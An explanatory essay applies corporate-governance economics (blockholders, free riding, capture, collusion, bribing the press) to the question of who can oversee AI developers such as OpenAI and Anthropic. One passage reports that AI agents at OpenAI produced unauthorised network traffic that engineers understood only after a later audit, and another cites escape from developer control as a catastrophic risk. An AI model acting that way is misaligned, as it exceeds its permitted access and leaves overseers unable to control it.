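# Concentrated informed monitors and diffuse public scrutiny in the oversight of AI developers

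## Who can check an AI developer, and what they need to know

Oversight of AI developers means that people outside the management team check how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build, use and release their most capable models. A concentrated monitor, such as a big investor or a board of directors, is one of a few parties with a large stake, a mandate or privileged access that lets it examine a company closely. Diffuse scrutiny comes from many outsiders, each with little at stake and mostly public information. The comparison is much older than AI. In 1932 the American scholars Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means warned that ownership of large companies could scatter among so many shareholders that none of them would have reason to watch the managers. Economists have argued ever since about how far a few large owners solve that problem.

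A developer whose tests suggest that a new model may be able to break into well-defended computer systems can release the model, keep it for internal work, or hold it back until the safeguards improve. OpenAI faced a version of this choice in August 2026, when its tests of a model called Astra could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company chose caution, and announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that one very large training run was on hold. If management had been less cautious, who outside it would have known enough to object, and whose objection would have counted?

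Outsiders notice when an AI developer releases a model but may well miss one used only inside the company. According to the blog post *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish how they review the risks when they decide to deploy a model or to use it extensively internally.

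At Anthropic and OpenAI, company policy gives release decisions to very few people. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and one designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint most of its directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve it in advance only when the company's case relies heavily on the argument that rival models make its own added risk small. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Each company can rewrite its own policy. An outsider who objects to a decision has to influence one of these people or someone with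 power over them.

### The monitors

Large investors see a great deal of an AI developer's business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to its report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the deals gave the investors, to varying degrees, technical details of the models and information about the developers' finances and customer usage. Some deals also gave them consultation rights or potential influence through board seats. This access is unusually good, but revenue and usage figures are poor evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

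A board of directors can usually dismiss the chief executive, which gives it more power inside the company than any other monitor on the list. But it relies largely on what management sends it. OpenAI's board committee on safety can at least demand further reports.

Evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or examine its safety practices, see what the developer agrees to show them. An outside reviewer of one of Anthropic's risk reports receives a nearly complete text and may publish its disagreements if it leaves out confidential details. Anthropic has committed to such a review only in certain cases, chiefly when a report covers a model past a high capability threshold and the public version omits important information. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is looser still, the company "may" seek the views of outside experts. Evaluators "can look and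 warn, but not stop", according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development.

On the diffuse side, journalists work from published documents and from people willing to talk to them, and they can publish what they find. OpenAI counts the press, along with users and regulators, among the channels through which it may learn of a safety incident. Campaigners read much the same documents and can organise a boycott or lobby a legislature. Customers see how the released product behaves and can switch to another provider, but they can't see a model that stays inside the company. The wider public can read the developer's published safety reports, follow the news and vote.

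Employees who speak out only partly fit the diffuse group. Anthropic has committed to sharing its complete risk reports with at least 200 staff, so some of them may know more than any outside evaluator. But an employee who goes public usually does so alone and without a mandate, and the information has no effect until a newspaper, a director or an official takes it up.

Officials and regulators act on information from both groups. In California, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and members of the public can also submit reports. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. It also receives regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which the law keeps out of public records, so outsiders cannot read them. Federal power is less orderly. A government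 directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models by late June 2026, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), yet a few weeks later Fortune (2026) described the federal framework for evaluating models as voluntary and unpublished.

### The basic concepts

The agency problem is that owners who hire someone to act for them cannot count on that person to put their interests first. For example, a caretaker paid to look after a house while the family lives abroad might heat the rooms he uses and let the roof leak. In a company, the shareholders are the owners and the managers act for them. *Blockholders and Corporate Governance*, by the finance professor Edmans, explains that managers may put in too little effort, spend on wasteful projects or overpay themselves because they own too little of the company to bear much of the loss.

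Unequal information makes the problem hard to fix. Like the seller of a used car, an AI developer knows more about its product than outsiders do, because it builds the model, designs many of the tests and decides which results to publish. California's law narrows the gap by requiring published reports, but it lets developers redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify what they removed.

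Free riding means leaving monitoring to others while sharing in the benefit. Suppose the stairwell light breaks in a block of twenty flats. An electrician charges £80 to fix it, and a working light is worth £10 to each household. The repair is worth £200 in all, but no household gains by paying for it alone, so the stairs may stay dark for months. If one landlord owns ten of the flats, the light is worth £100 to him, so he pays for the repair and everyone else gets the light for nothing.

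Edmans and Holderness (2016) argue in *The role of blockholders in governance* that a firm with a million shareholders can still be well governed if one of them owns enough to make monitoring worthwhile. Such an owner is called a blockholder. The conventional threshold is 5% of the shares, although Edmans and Holderness find no theoretical basis for that or any other threshold. Blockholders can discipline managers through voice (intervening) or exit (selling their shares and pushing down the price). An activist investor is a shareholder who buys or uses a stake to change how a company is run. Diffuse public scrutiny has no equivalent of a blockholder. A citizen who spends a week reading safety reports gives up the whole week but receives only a small share of any benefit, which is one reason to ask who pays journalists and campaigners to do the reading.

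Capture occurs when a monitor comes to serve the party it monitors, through money, career, friendship or dependence on access. A surveyor who gets most of his work from one estate agent soon learns to report less damp, even if nobody bribes him. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a blunt test for anyone who supervises an AI developer: "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". (Three of the four work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the subject.) By that test, Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are a partial defence against capture. They exclude reviewers with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they discourage the use of teams whose income depends entirely on AI developers. The company still picks the reviewers, although its trust must approve the choice.

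Contracts can have a similar effect even if the monitor's attitude doesn't change. A contract may give the developer a redaction right, which is the power to remove information from an evaluator's published report. This can make an honest evaluator's report vaguer than the evaluator intended.

### Failing shareholders and harming outsiders

A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning may please its customers and owners, but it keeps the neighbours awake. This is an external harm, meaning damage that falls on people other than the company and its owners. If a stricter owner takes over, counts the takings every night and sacks idle staff, the agency problem shrinks but the neighbours are no better off. If music sells drinks, the new owner may play it even louder.

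Most research on corporate governance is about managers who neglect shareholders' interests. Edmans defines governance as the mechanisms that make managers act in those interests, so the natural measure of its success is the value of the firm. Worry about AI is mostly about harm to people outside the company. California's definition of catastrophic risk, which does not count losses to shareholders, is a fair guide to these worries. It covers a single incident in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

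The two problems overlap. Lawsuits and lost customers cost shareholders money, so a large investor has some reason to care whether a model injures people, and a manager who hides a dangerous test result from the board may be failing both shareholders and the public. But the overlap ends when the harm gets very large. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so damage beyond the company's worth falls on other people. Delay also costs shareholders money now, while much of the harm it might prevent would fall on others. A well-informed investor could examine the model in the opening example and conclude, correctly from its own point of view, that management was being too slow. So a finding that large shareholders raise the value of companies doesn't show whether they would make an AI developer safer or more reckless.

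Large investors can also have interests that other shareholders do not share. Edmans gives the example of a blockholder who gets the firm to buy at inflated prices from another company the blockholder owns. FTC staff found that the AI partnerships required developers to spend a large part of the money they received on the investor's own cloud services. The investor therefore earns more when the developer trains and runs more models, whatever happens to the value of the developer's shares. The finding does not show that anyone overpaid.

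A public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Their directors must therefore consider the people the company affects, but the legal form alone gives those people neither information nor a vote.

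### Three questions for the evidence

People have reason to monitor an AI developer if they hold a stake in it, are paid to monitor it, have a legal duty to do so, or want a good story. What they look for also matters, since an investor may study a company closely for years without asking about harm to anyone else.

A developer could compromise a monitor's independence, most obviously with money, but also by controlling access. An evaluator that needs access to next year's model, or a reporter who needs the next interview, could lose it by displeasing the developer.

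Effective oversight of an AI developer depends on who has good information and whether it reaches someone who can act in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it now belong to different parties, with nothing to connect them. Even people with access may not understand what they see. By their account, OpenAI's own engineers saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

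A monitor with close access to an AI developer knows more than an outsider but can be less independent, because the developer can withdraw that access. How serious this tradeoff is in practice is an empirical question, and some kinds of available evidence can support much stronger conclusions than others.

Economic models show what follows from assumptions about stakes and costs, but not whether those assumptions fit an AI developer. Studies of investors use data from real companies, but separating cause from effect in them is difficult. As Edmans points out, an investor may buy into a firm because it expects the firm to improve. An unspoken threat to sell can also discipline managers without appearing in the data. In one count, 96% of US firms had a shareholder with at least 5%, which leaves few companies without a large owner for comparison. Surveys cover some of the private conversations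 missing from the data, but they rely on investors' own accounts.

Experiments on auditors provide the best evidence on financial capture, because they can change who pays the auditor while keeping the rest of the job the same. But auditors usually check accounts against an agreed standard, and Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established procedures exist for outside review of AI risk reports. Studies of the press and of disclosure rules come closest to measuring external harm, because they can track pollution or injuries as well as profits, but they miss harm that nobody exposed.

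Case reports about OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals are directly relevant, but there are few of them, and much of the evidence comes from the companies or from people in dispute with them. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because the law requires companies to publish so little.

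## When a large shareholder pays to monitor

Suppose a company has a billion shares trading at $100 each, and its managers run it slightly badly. Someone who forced through the right changes could raise its value by 1%, to $101 a share. The work would cost $20 million in research, legal fees and time. Shareholders would together gain $1 billion, fifty times the cost, but each decides separately whether to pay. Since 1980, economists have built models to work out which shareholders, if any, would do so.

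### Free riding on a takeover

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Takeover Bids, the Free-Rider Problem, and the Theory of the Corporation*, showed how small shareholders can unintentionally stop an outsider from buying the whole company, fixing it and keeping the profit. In the simplest version, the bidder starts with no shares, everyone can work out what the company will be worth after the takeover, and there are so many owners that each expects the bid to succeed or fail whatever he does. Suppose the bidder offers $100.60 a share. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed would rather keep a share that will soon be worth $101, so he and the others refuse to sell for less than that. At $101 the bidder makes nothing from the improvement and still has to pay the $20 million, so she never bids.

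This is an unusual kind of free riding, because the shareholders collect the benefit in advance, through the price. *Activism and Takeovers* (Burkart and Lee, 2019) compares it with the ordinary kind, in which an investor campaigns for changes and the other owners benefit without sharing the cost. In its example, an investor owns 10% of a company and can raise its value from 0 to 100 at a private cost of 8. She earns 10 on her original stake and keeps 2 after costs whether she campaigns or buys control, because the price of any extra shares she buys already includes the full increase in value.

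Grossman and Hart's remedy was an exception in the company's charter that let a successful bidder withhold part of the gain from shareholders who had refused to sell. If the bidder in the example could withhold 50 cents per unsold share, each of those shares would be worth $100.50, and the offer of $100.60 would look attractive. The drawback is that the same clause would help a bidder who wanted to loot the company.

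The result also depends on everyone knowing that the bid will succeed. *Takeover Bids below the Expected Value of Minority Shares*, a later paper on the same problem, shows that the result does not always hold when the outcome is uncertain. A shareholder who turns down $100.60 may then be left with a share worth $100 if the bid fails. Free riding therefore makes takeovers harder but not impossible.

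### The large holder's calculation

In *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control*, Shleifer and Vishny (1986) changed one assumption by having the bidder already own a sizeable minority of the shares. When the improvement raises the value of those shares, she gains without having to buy them.

A shareholder who owns a fraction *a* of the company acts if *a* times the total gain is greater than the cost. *Blockholders* (Edmans and Holderness, 2017) uses this condition as the starting point for its survey of the theory. In the example, *a* × $1 billion has to exceed $20 million, so she needs more than 2%. A holder of 3% would gain $30 million and keep $10 million after costs, while the other shareholders would gain $970 million without paying anything. A holder of 0.1% would gain only $1 million from the same $20 million of work, so he stays passive even if he knows that the managers are failing.

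The $20 million figure is a plausible order of magnitude. Burkart and Lee cite an estimate by the economist Nickolay Gantchev that US activist campaigns from 2000 to 2007 cost $10.5 million on average.

Even a large shareholder monitors less than would be best for shareholders as a group. If an intervention would raise the company's value by $1 billion, shareholders together gain as long as it costs less than that, but a 5% holder will spend no more than $50 million on it. Dividing a block among several investors makes this worse. Four investors with 1.5% each own 6% together, but none will pay for a $20 million intervention alone, because each would gain only $15 million.

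The percentage can mislead, though. Edmans and Holderness point out that when the gain grows in proportion to the company's value, the holder's incentive depends on the dollar value of the stake. The 2% stake in the example is worth $2 billion. If the same 1% improvement were available at the same cost in a company worth $1 trillion, a 0.2% stake would be enough, while in a company worth $10 billion it would take 20%. The conventional 5% threshold would exclude the investor with 0.2%.

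In Shleifer and Vishny's full model, which is about takeovers, the large shareholder knows how much she can improve the company, but the small shareholders have to guess. She needs a majority of the shares to carry out her plan. An investor who starts with a small stake will bid only if the improvement is very large, so small shareholders infer from her bid that the shares are worth a lot more. An investor with a big stake will bid even for a modest improvement. Small shareholders therefore expect less from her bid and accept a lower price, which makes bidding cheaper still. In the model, larger blocks lead to more frequent intervention and more valuable companies.

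A large shareholder can also seek changes without buying the company. She can run a proxy fight, asking other shareholders to vote for her candidates for the board, or she can talk to the managers. Edmans explains that talking is cheaper but achieves only part of the improvement, because the same people remain in charge. In *The Evolution of the Market for Corporate Control* (2025), an informed large shareholder chooses between bidding for the company herself and starting a sale to another buyer, and starting a sale becomes more common as more investors enter the market.

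Even with a stake above the threshold, she may sell instead of intervening. Suppose traders think there is an even chance that the 3% holder will intervene, so the shares trade at $100.50. Intervening would leave her $10 million better off. If she instead quietly sells her 30 million shares, which are worth $100 each without intervention, she makes $15 million and bears no costs. Some economists concluded from this that shares should be hard to trade, so that large owners would have to stay and fix problems. But the same market would also let her buy another 30 million shares at $100.50 before intervening, which would add $15 million to her gain. When the investor also chooses the size of her initial stake, as in a 1998 model by Ernst Maug that Edmans summarises, easy trading on balance encourages intervention.

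### Discipline by selling

Many American blockholders own too little of a company to force decisions on it. In one study that Edmans cites, only one in five large US firms had a shareholder with a stake of at least 20%, the study's threshold for control. If direct intervention ("voice") were the only way to discipline managers, it would be hard to explain why so many investors hold mid-sized stakes.

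Edmans (2009), in *Blockholder Trading, Market Efficiency, and Managerial Myopia*, offers an explanation based on exit. Heavy research spending and incompetent management both lower a company's profits this year. Outsiders who see only the profits can't tell which is the cause, so a manager who cares about this year's share price has a reason to cut research. In a survey Edmans cites, 78% of executives said they would sacrifice long-term value to meet earnings targets.

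In his model, a company that reports poor earnings is equally likely to be valuable or worthless. A blockholder who cannot intervene can still pay to find out more. If she makes no effort, her information is right half the time. With effort *m*, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is right (1 + *m*)/2 of the time, so an effort of 0.6 makes it right in 80% of cases. The cost rises with the square of the effort. When her information is bad, she sells and the price falls further. When it is good, she keeps her shares, and the price falls less because other traders expect an informed owner to sell if the company is failing. The manager can then invest for the long term with less damage to the share price. Her trading has this effect even though she only wants to avoid holding bad shares.

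A trader with no shares could do the same research, but Edmans assumes that short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price) is impossible or expensive. Bad news is then valuable only to investors who have shares to sell, and more valuable the more they have. But if one investor holds most of the company, few shares change hands, and she cannot sell many without driving the price down, so she has less reason to investigate. In Edmans's model the best block is therefore of moderate size, whereas in Shleifer and Vishny's a bigger block always increases the value of the firm.

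*The "Wall Street Walk" and Shareholder Activism* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2009) also studies a large shareholder who can influence managers only by threatening to sell. She sometimes has to sell because she needs cash, so buyers cannot be sure that a sale means bad news. The threat often makes managers behave better, but it can backfire. Suppose everyone can see that a manager has started a worthwhile project, but only the large shareholder knows that it will earn less than others expect. The share price reflects their higher expectations, so she sells, the price falls, and the manager suffers for having started the project.

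The threat to sell also has to be believable. Many blockholders are fund managers who invest other people's money, and in Dasgupta and Piacentino's *The Wall Street Walk when Blockholders Compete for Flows*, competition for clients weakens the threat. A fund manager who sells a large holding is admitting that she should not have bought it, so she may keep it. Dividing a block among several investors can make exit more effective, even though it weakens voice. Edmans and Gustavo Manso show that a single holder sells slowly to protect the price, whereas several holders compete to sell first, so their information reaches the price sooner.

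### Share prices as evidence about managers

In Bengt Holmström and Jean Tirole's *Market Liquidity and Performance Monitoring* (1993), small traders do the monitoring. Shareholders in the model cannot observe how hard a manager works, and this year's profits are a poor guide. A speculator will pay to learn what the company is really worth only if she can profit by trading on what she learns. To do so, she needs other people to trade for unrelated reasons, such as paying school fees. Otherwise everyone would guess what her orders meant, and the price would move before she could gain. The more people trade for such reasons, the more she spends on research and the better the share price reflects the manager's work. The company can then improve his incentives by tying his pay more closely to the price.

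In Holmström and Tirole's model, a large owner who never trades reduces the number of shares in circulation, which makes the price less informative. Edmans argues, by contrast, that blockholders have the strongest reason to research the intangible facts that matter for long-term investment, and that a market without them would rely mainly on published earnings. Holmström and Tirole's model still supports diffuse scrutiny, at least for facts that somebody can make money from. People who trade for ordinary reasons pay for the research, because on average they lose money to the better-informed speculator.

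Timing also limits what share prices can do. Tirole (2005), in *The Theory of Corporate Finance*, separates information that can improve a decision before managers take it from information that only measures how well they did. A venture capitalist on the board may collect the first kind, while a speculator needs only the second. Rewards and punishments after the fact can still shape behaviour, because managers anticipate them. But if a decision could do irreversible damage, a later fall in the share price is a poor substitute for someone who could have objected beforehand. Tirole also notes that once one investor has collected information, others can have it at very little cost. This makes it sensible to leave monitoring to one or a few investors, but it also tempts the rest to free ride on them.

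### When the harm falls on outsiders

In all of these models, monitoring is good if it raises the company's value. Suppose the same company is considering a safeguard that would cost it $300 million, save it $200 million in expected losses from, say, lawsuits and lost customers, and spare outsiders $5 billion of harm. The safeguard would produce a net gain of $4.9 billion for everyone taken together, but would leave the company $100 million worse off.

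An owner who considers only this company's value loses her share of that $100 million. The loss is $100,000 for a holder of 0.1%, $5 million for a holder of 5%, and the full $100 million for a sole owner, so all of them oppose the safeguard. A larger stake increases the loss and gives the owner more reason to act. An owner with more than 20% would lose more than $20 million, so if the managers wanted to adopt the safeguard, it would pay her to run a campaign like the one described earlier to stop them.

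Exit, the selling of shares by dissatisfied shareholders, also discourages the safeguard. Well-informed traders would value the company at $99.90 a share with the safeguard and $100 without it, so a manager whose pay follows the share price loses money by protecting outsiders. Better research by traders makes this loss more certain.

The answer changes if the company has to pay for more of the damage. If courts made the company compensate outsiders for just over 2% of the $5 billion, the safeguard would save the company more than it cost, and every owner would favour it. A large shareholder also helps when managers are neglecting a safeguard that is in the company's interest. If the expected savings were $400 million instead of $200 million, adopting the safeguard would make the company $100 million richer, and any holder with more than 20% would find it worth spending $20 million to insist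 on it. Smaller holders would favour the safeguard too, but would leave the work to someone else.

### Owners who hold many companies

A pension fund that owns a slice of nearly every listed company is in a different position, because it may also own shares in some of the outside companies that suffer. Suppose it holds 5% of the company with the safeguard and has no monitoring costs. The safeguard costs it $5 million through that holding. The fund is better off supporting the safeguard if its other investments would otherwise bear more than $5 million, or 0.1%, of the $5 billion harm.

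That 0.1% means losses that reach the fund itself. If the fund owns 5% of every company, the other companies together have to bear more than 2% of the harm, because only a twentieth of their losses falls on the fund. An investor with 1% of every company would reach the same conclusion, since both sides of the comparison shrink in proportion. But an investor with 20% of this company and the same other holdings as before would need those holdings to bear 0.4% of the harm instead of 0.1%. An investor cares about outsiders because her investments are spread across companies, and a bigger stake in the company doing the harm makes her care less.

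Monitoring costs make the test harder to pass. If the fund has to spend $20 million to get the safeguard adopted, it needs to avoid $25 million of losses elsewhere, or 0.5% of the harm. A fund that owns 5% of every company would avoid that much only if the other companies bore more than 10% of the harm. Spreading the same money across more companies also leaves the fund a smaller stake in each, which makes the cost of monitoring each one harder to justify. A well-diversified investor may therefore have good reason to object to a dangerous product but never look closely enough to discover it.

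Some economists see a different advantage in common ownership, where one investor holds stakes in many firms. In a model by Edmans, Doron Levit and Devin Reilly, an investor with many holdings who suddenly needs cash can choose to sell the worst ones. Other traders then treat a sale as a clear sign of poor management, so selling disciplines managers more strongly. This argument is about managers who fail their shareholders and has no bearing on whether anyone counts external harm.

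The argument that diversified owners will protect the public has some large gaps. A death or an injury is a terrible loss to a family but may barely change the value of a portfolio. Some of the fund's other companies may also do better without the safeguard, for instance because they supply the developer or build on its product, and those gains have to be subtracted from the safeguard's benefit to the fund. The fund's managers also receive little of that benefit. If they charge an annual fee of 0.1% of assets, saving the fund $5 million brings them $5,000 a year, which is too little to pay for much monitoring.

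### What concentration costs

A manager who expects to be overruled has less reason to come up with ideas. Edmans and Holderness summarise a 1997 model of this problem by Mike Burkart, Denis Gromb and Fausto Panunzi. The manager must work to find possible projects, and he hopes to carry out the one he would most enjoy running. A large shareholder examines what he has found and insists on the project that is best for the company. She is right to do so once the projects have been found, but the manager expects it and searches less, so the company may have fewer good projects to choose from. The best size for her block of shares is therefore less than the whole company, because the manager can count on an owner with a limited stake to interfere less often.

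Whether this harms outsiders depends on what the manager would have found. A research director who expects close supervision might stop looking for new products, or for safer ways to build existing ones.

Large shareholders can also take private benefits, meaning gains that the other owners do not share. Some are harmless, such as the prestige of owning part of a sports team. Others, such as the profit from selling to the company at inflated prices, reduce the company's value. A 10% shareholder whose own business overcharges the company by $50 million loses $5 million on her shares but gains $50 million through the business.

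Votes can be compromised too. Edmans and Holderness cite evidence that mutual funds have sided with underperforming managers to keep those companies' business, and monitors may collude with managers in other ways. An investor with much of her fortune in one company may also block risky projects that diversified shareholders would like. If those projects would endanger outsiders, they benefit from her caution, but only as long as the danger threatens her own money.

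A better-informed large shareholder is not always a better influence on a company. In Goldman and Wang's *Weak Governance by Informed Active Shareholders* (2021), an investor can influence a takeover decision and later trade on what he learns about it. The prospect of trading may lead him to support takeovers that destroy value or to oppose good ones. Under some conditions, giving him more influence lowers the company's value.

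### Owners who care about harm

The owners discussed so far have cared only about money. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales dropped this assumption in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They argue that Milton Friedman's view, that a company should make profits and let its shareholders do good with them if they wish, works only if shareholders can repair a harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. For example, if a retailer sells high-capacity gun magazines, shareholders who worry about mass shootings might do better to stop the sales than to give the profits to a gun-control campaign. Similarly, in the safeguard example, shareholders could not prevent $5 billion of harm by donating the $100 million that the company saves by omitting the safeguard.

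Hart and Zingales conclude that managers should pursue what shareholders want, including what they want for ethical reasons, and that shareholders should vote on such questions. They assume that people feel responsible for a harm when their own decision helps to cause it. Now suppose the company has adopted the safeguard, and a bidder who plans to scrap it offers slightly more than the current share price. Each small shareholder thinks his own decision won't affect whether the bid succeeds, so he sells without feeling responsible. The safeguard may then disappear even though most shareholders would have voted to keep it.

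Free riding over the price may hinder the bidder here, since shareholders who expect the company to be worth more without the safeguard will hold out for that higher value. Bond and Levit (2024), in *(Ir)responsible Takeovers*, model this problem together with free riding over the external harm and find that the two offset each other. Much depends on whether shareholders who have sold their shares still care about the harm the company does.

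Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compared the two ways of acting on such concerns in *Exit versus Voice* (2022). In their model, companies can either operate cleanly at extra cost or harm outsiders, and managers maximise the share price unless shareholders vote otherwise. Investors are well diversified, give at least a little weight to other people's welfare, and vote as though their own vote decided the result.

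Under these assumptions, a shareholder needs little concern for other people to vote for the safeguard. It costs an investor with $100,000 in the company $100 and brings other people about $4.9 billion, so he votes for it if he values a dollar to somebody else at more than about two millionths of a cent. A holder of 5% would lose $5 million, so she has to value that dollar at about a tenth of a cent. That is still very little, but it is about fifty thousand times what the smaller investor needs, because the large stake that makes it worth her while to investigate the managers also increases her loss from the safeguard.

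Selling works less well because somebody has to buy the shares, and buyers who care only about profits will take a few more for just a small discount. In the example, a manager who looked only at the share price would adopt the safeguard only if the discount reached ten cents on a $100 share and lasted for as long as the company went without it. That could happen, but each seller moves the price very slightly, gives up an investment he wanted to hold, and loses his vote, leaving the decision to people who care less. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales find that voting leads to the best outcome for society when a majority of investors are socially responsible, whereas exit does so only if all investors are, and to a significant degree. If most investors are purely selfish, voting fails and exit is the better strategy, though it generally falls short too.

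These results depend on a vote that many shareholders do not have. Boards make most decisions without asking them, shareholder resolutions are often only advisory, and a founder or a special class of shares may control the outcome. Fund managers usually vote on behalf of small savers and may feel bound to vote for the highest return. Votes are also counted per share, so the "majority" is a majority of wealth, and those who would suffer the harm may own no shares. Shareholders who agree that harm matters may still disagree about how likely it is.

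Lack of information is perhaps the hardest problem. The investor with $100,000 in the company is supposed to know that the safeguard works, what it costs and how much harm it prevents. But his vote will almost certainly not change the outcome, so he has little reason to find out. He might happily vote for the safeguard if he knew the facts, but someone else would have to uncover them and tell him.

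## Why monitors keep quiet, and what publicity changes

A person who uncovers a company's secret still has to decide whether to tell anyone. The company may offer him money or future work to keep quiet. Economists have modelled this kind of bargain since the 1980s.

### The price of silence

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied an organisation with three levels: an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker knows whether his job is easy or hard. The owner sees only how much the worker produces, so a worker with an easy job can work slowly and claim that it was hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how hard the job is and sometimes finds nothing. He can't forge proof, but he can hide it and say that he found nothing.

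Suppose the worker gains $10,000 by hiding that a job is easy and working slowly. A supervisor on a fixed salary gains nothing by reporting him, so a small favour is enough to keep the supervisor quiet. The owner can respond by paying the supervisor a bonus for each proof he hands over. If the bonus is more than $10,000, the worker cannot afford to match it. A smaller bonus is enough if favours cost the worker more than they are worth to the supervisor. If the worker has to spend $2 to give the supervisor something worth $1, he can offer at most $5,000 of value, so the bonus only has to be slightly higher than that. The owner can also rewrite the worker's contract so that he gains less by hiding an easy job, but this usually means accepting lower output.

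A worker whose job really is hard wants the owner to know it, so nobody bribes the supervisor to hide the proof. An owner who pays the supervisor no bonus therefore learns mostly about the jobs that really are hard. Tirole argues that coalitions between workers and supervisors can considerably reduce both supervisors' effort and the information passed up an organisation.

The worker and the supervisor can also strike their bargain before any monitoring takes place. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) shows that the worker may pay the supervisor not to look at all, which leaves no hidden proof for anyone to find later. The owner can ignore this danger if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply.

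The owner in Tirole's model wants the truth because a slow worker costs him money, but an owner may prefer not to know about harm that falls on outsiders. The safeguard in the previous section would have left a company $100 million worse off and spared outsiders $5 billion of harm. Suppose the managers have secretly left it out and an inspector on the company's payroll can prove it. The managers want him to keep quiet, and so do any owners who care only about money. The people at risk would together pay far more than $100 million for his proof, but they don't know it exists. The inspector has a financial reason to speak only if somebody else, such as a regulator, rewards him on their behalf.

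### What a strict board doesn't hear

A monitor can also stay ignorant without making any bargain. In *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira consider directors who both advise and supervise the chief executive. If he tells them more, he gets better advice but gives them more grounds to interfere. Independent directors are tougher supervisors, so he may tell them less. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management.

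In an invented example, a friendly board hears about 80% of a company's serious problems and acts on half of those, so it deals with 40% of the total. A strict board hears about only 30%, because the chief executive tells it less, and acts on 90% of those, so it deals with 27%. The strict board would have to hear about more than 44% of the problems to deal with more of them than the friendly board does. It might manage this if it had its own sources, such as staff who report to it directly. Even directors who can demand further reports, as OpenAI's safety committee can, are unlikely to ask for the results of a test they have never heard of.

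Adams and Ferreira also compare single boards with dual systems, such as Germany's, in which one board runs the company and another supervises it. Separating advice from supervision would let a chief executive speak frankly to an adviser who cannot dismiss him. The supervisors would then need another way to learn what he had said.

The case for friendly boards is about shareholders' interests. A chief executive who trusts his directors may tell them that a product is dangerous, but if they care only about profit, they may just help him manage the lawsuits. His frankness benefits outsiders only if the directors count harm to outsiders as a reason to act.

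An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a similar problem, because the developer can restrict that access if it expects a harsh report. A rule that fixes in advance what the evaluator may see removes some of the developer's discretion.

### Buying a whole press

In the 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief under Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, politicians and media owners and kept careful records of the payments, some on video. The media received about a hundred times as much as the judges and politicians. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) offers a theory of when such payments are worthwhile and why silencing a large press costs so much.

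In their model, a politician in office is either good or bad, and voters can't tell which before the next election. If she is bad, the press may obtain proof. If it does, she makes a private offer to each outlet, and each outlet either accepts and suppresses the story or refuses and publishes it. Voters re-elect her unless they read bad news.

Suppose a scoop is worth $2 million to an outlet that publishes it alone, and silence is worth $30 million to the politician. If ten outlets all ran the story, they would share the audience and earn $200,000 each, but to keep them quiet she would have to pay each one the full $2 million, or $20 million in total. Paying nine outlets is useless if the tenth publishes, so she pays only when she expects everyone to accept. An outlet with an offer therefore knows that it will have the story to itself if it refuses, and it won't accept less than it would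 earn by publishing alone.

Silencing fourteen outlets costs $28 million, which leaves the politician $2 million better off than if the story came out. Silencing fifteen costs $30 million, so she breaks even. Silencing sixteen would cost $32 million, so she pays nobody and all sixteen publish.

In general, the politician can afford to silence *n* outlets if *n* × *τ* × *a* is no more than *r*. Here *a* is what a sole scoop is worth to an outlet, *r* is what silence is worth to the politician, and *τ* is what it costs her to give an outlet a dollar's worth of benefit, which the example assumed was $1. If anti-bribery laws force her to spend $2 for every dollar an outlet receives, she can profitably buy only seven. If a favour worth a dollar to a newspaper's owner costs her just 50 cents, she can buy 29. This is why ownership matters. Until 2003 the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's top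 three national newspapers, and a government could help the group by restricting car imports from Asia, without paying the newspapers anything.

The cost of reporting also matters because it affects how many news outlets there are. Suppose keeping a reporter on the subject costs an outlet $50,000, and there is an even chance of a story. If all the outlets publish what they find, the market can support twenty of them, too many for the politician to bribe. If the reporter costs $100,000, the market can support only ten, and the politician can bribe them all. A few more outlets may then open just to collect bribes.

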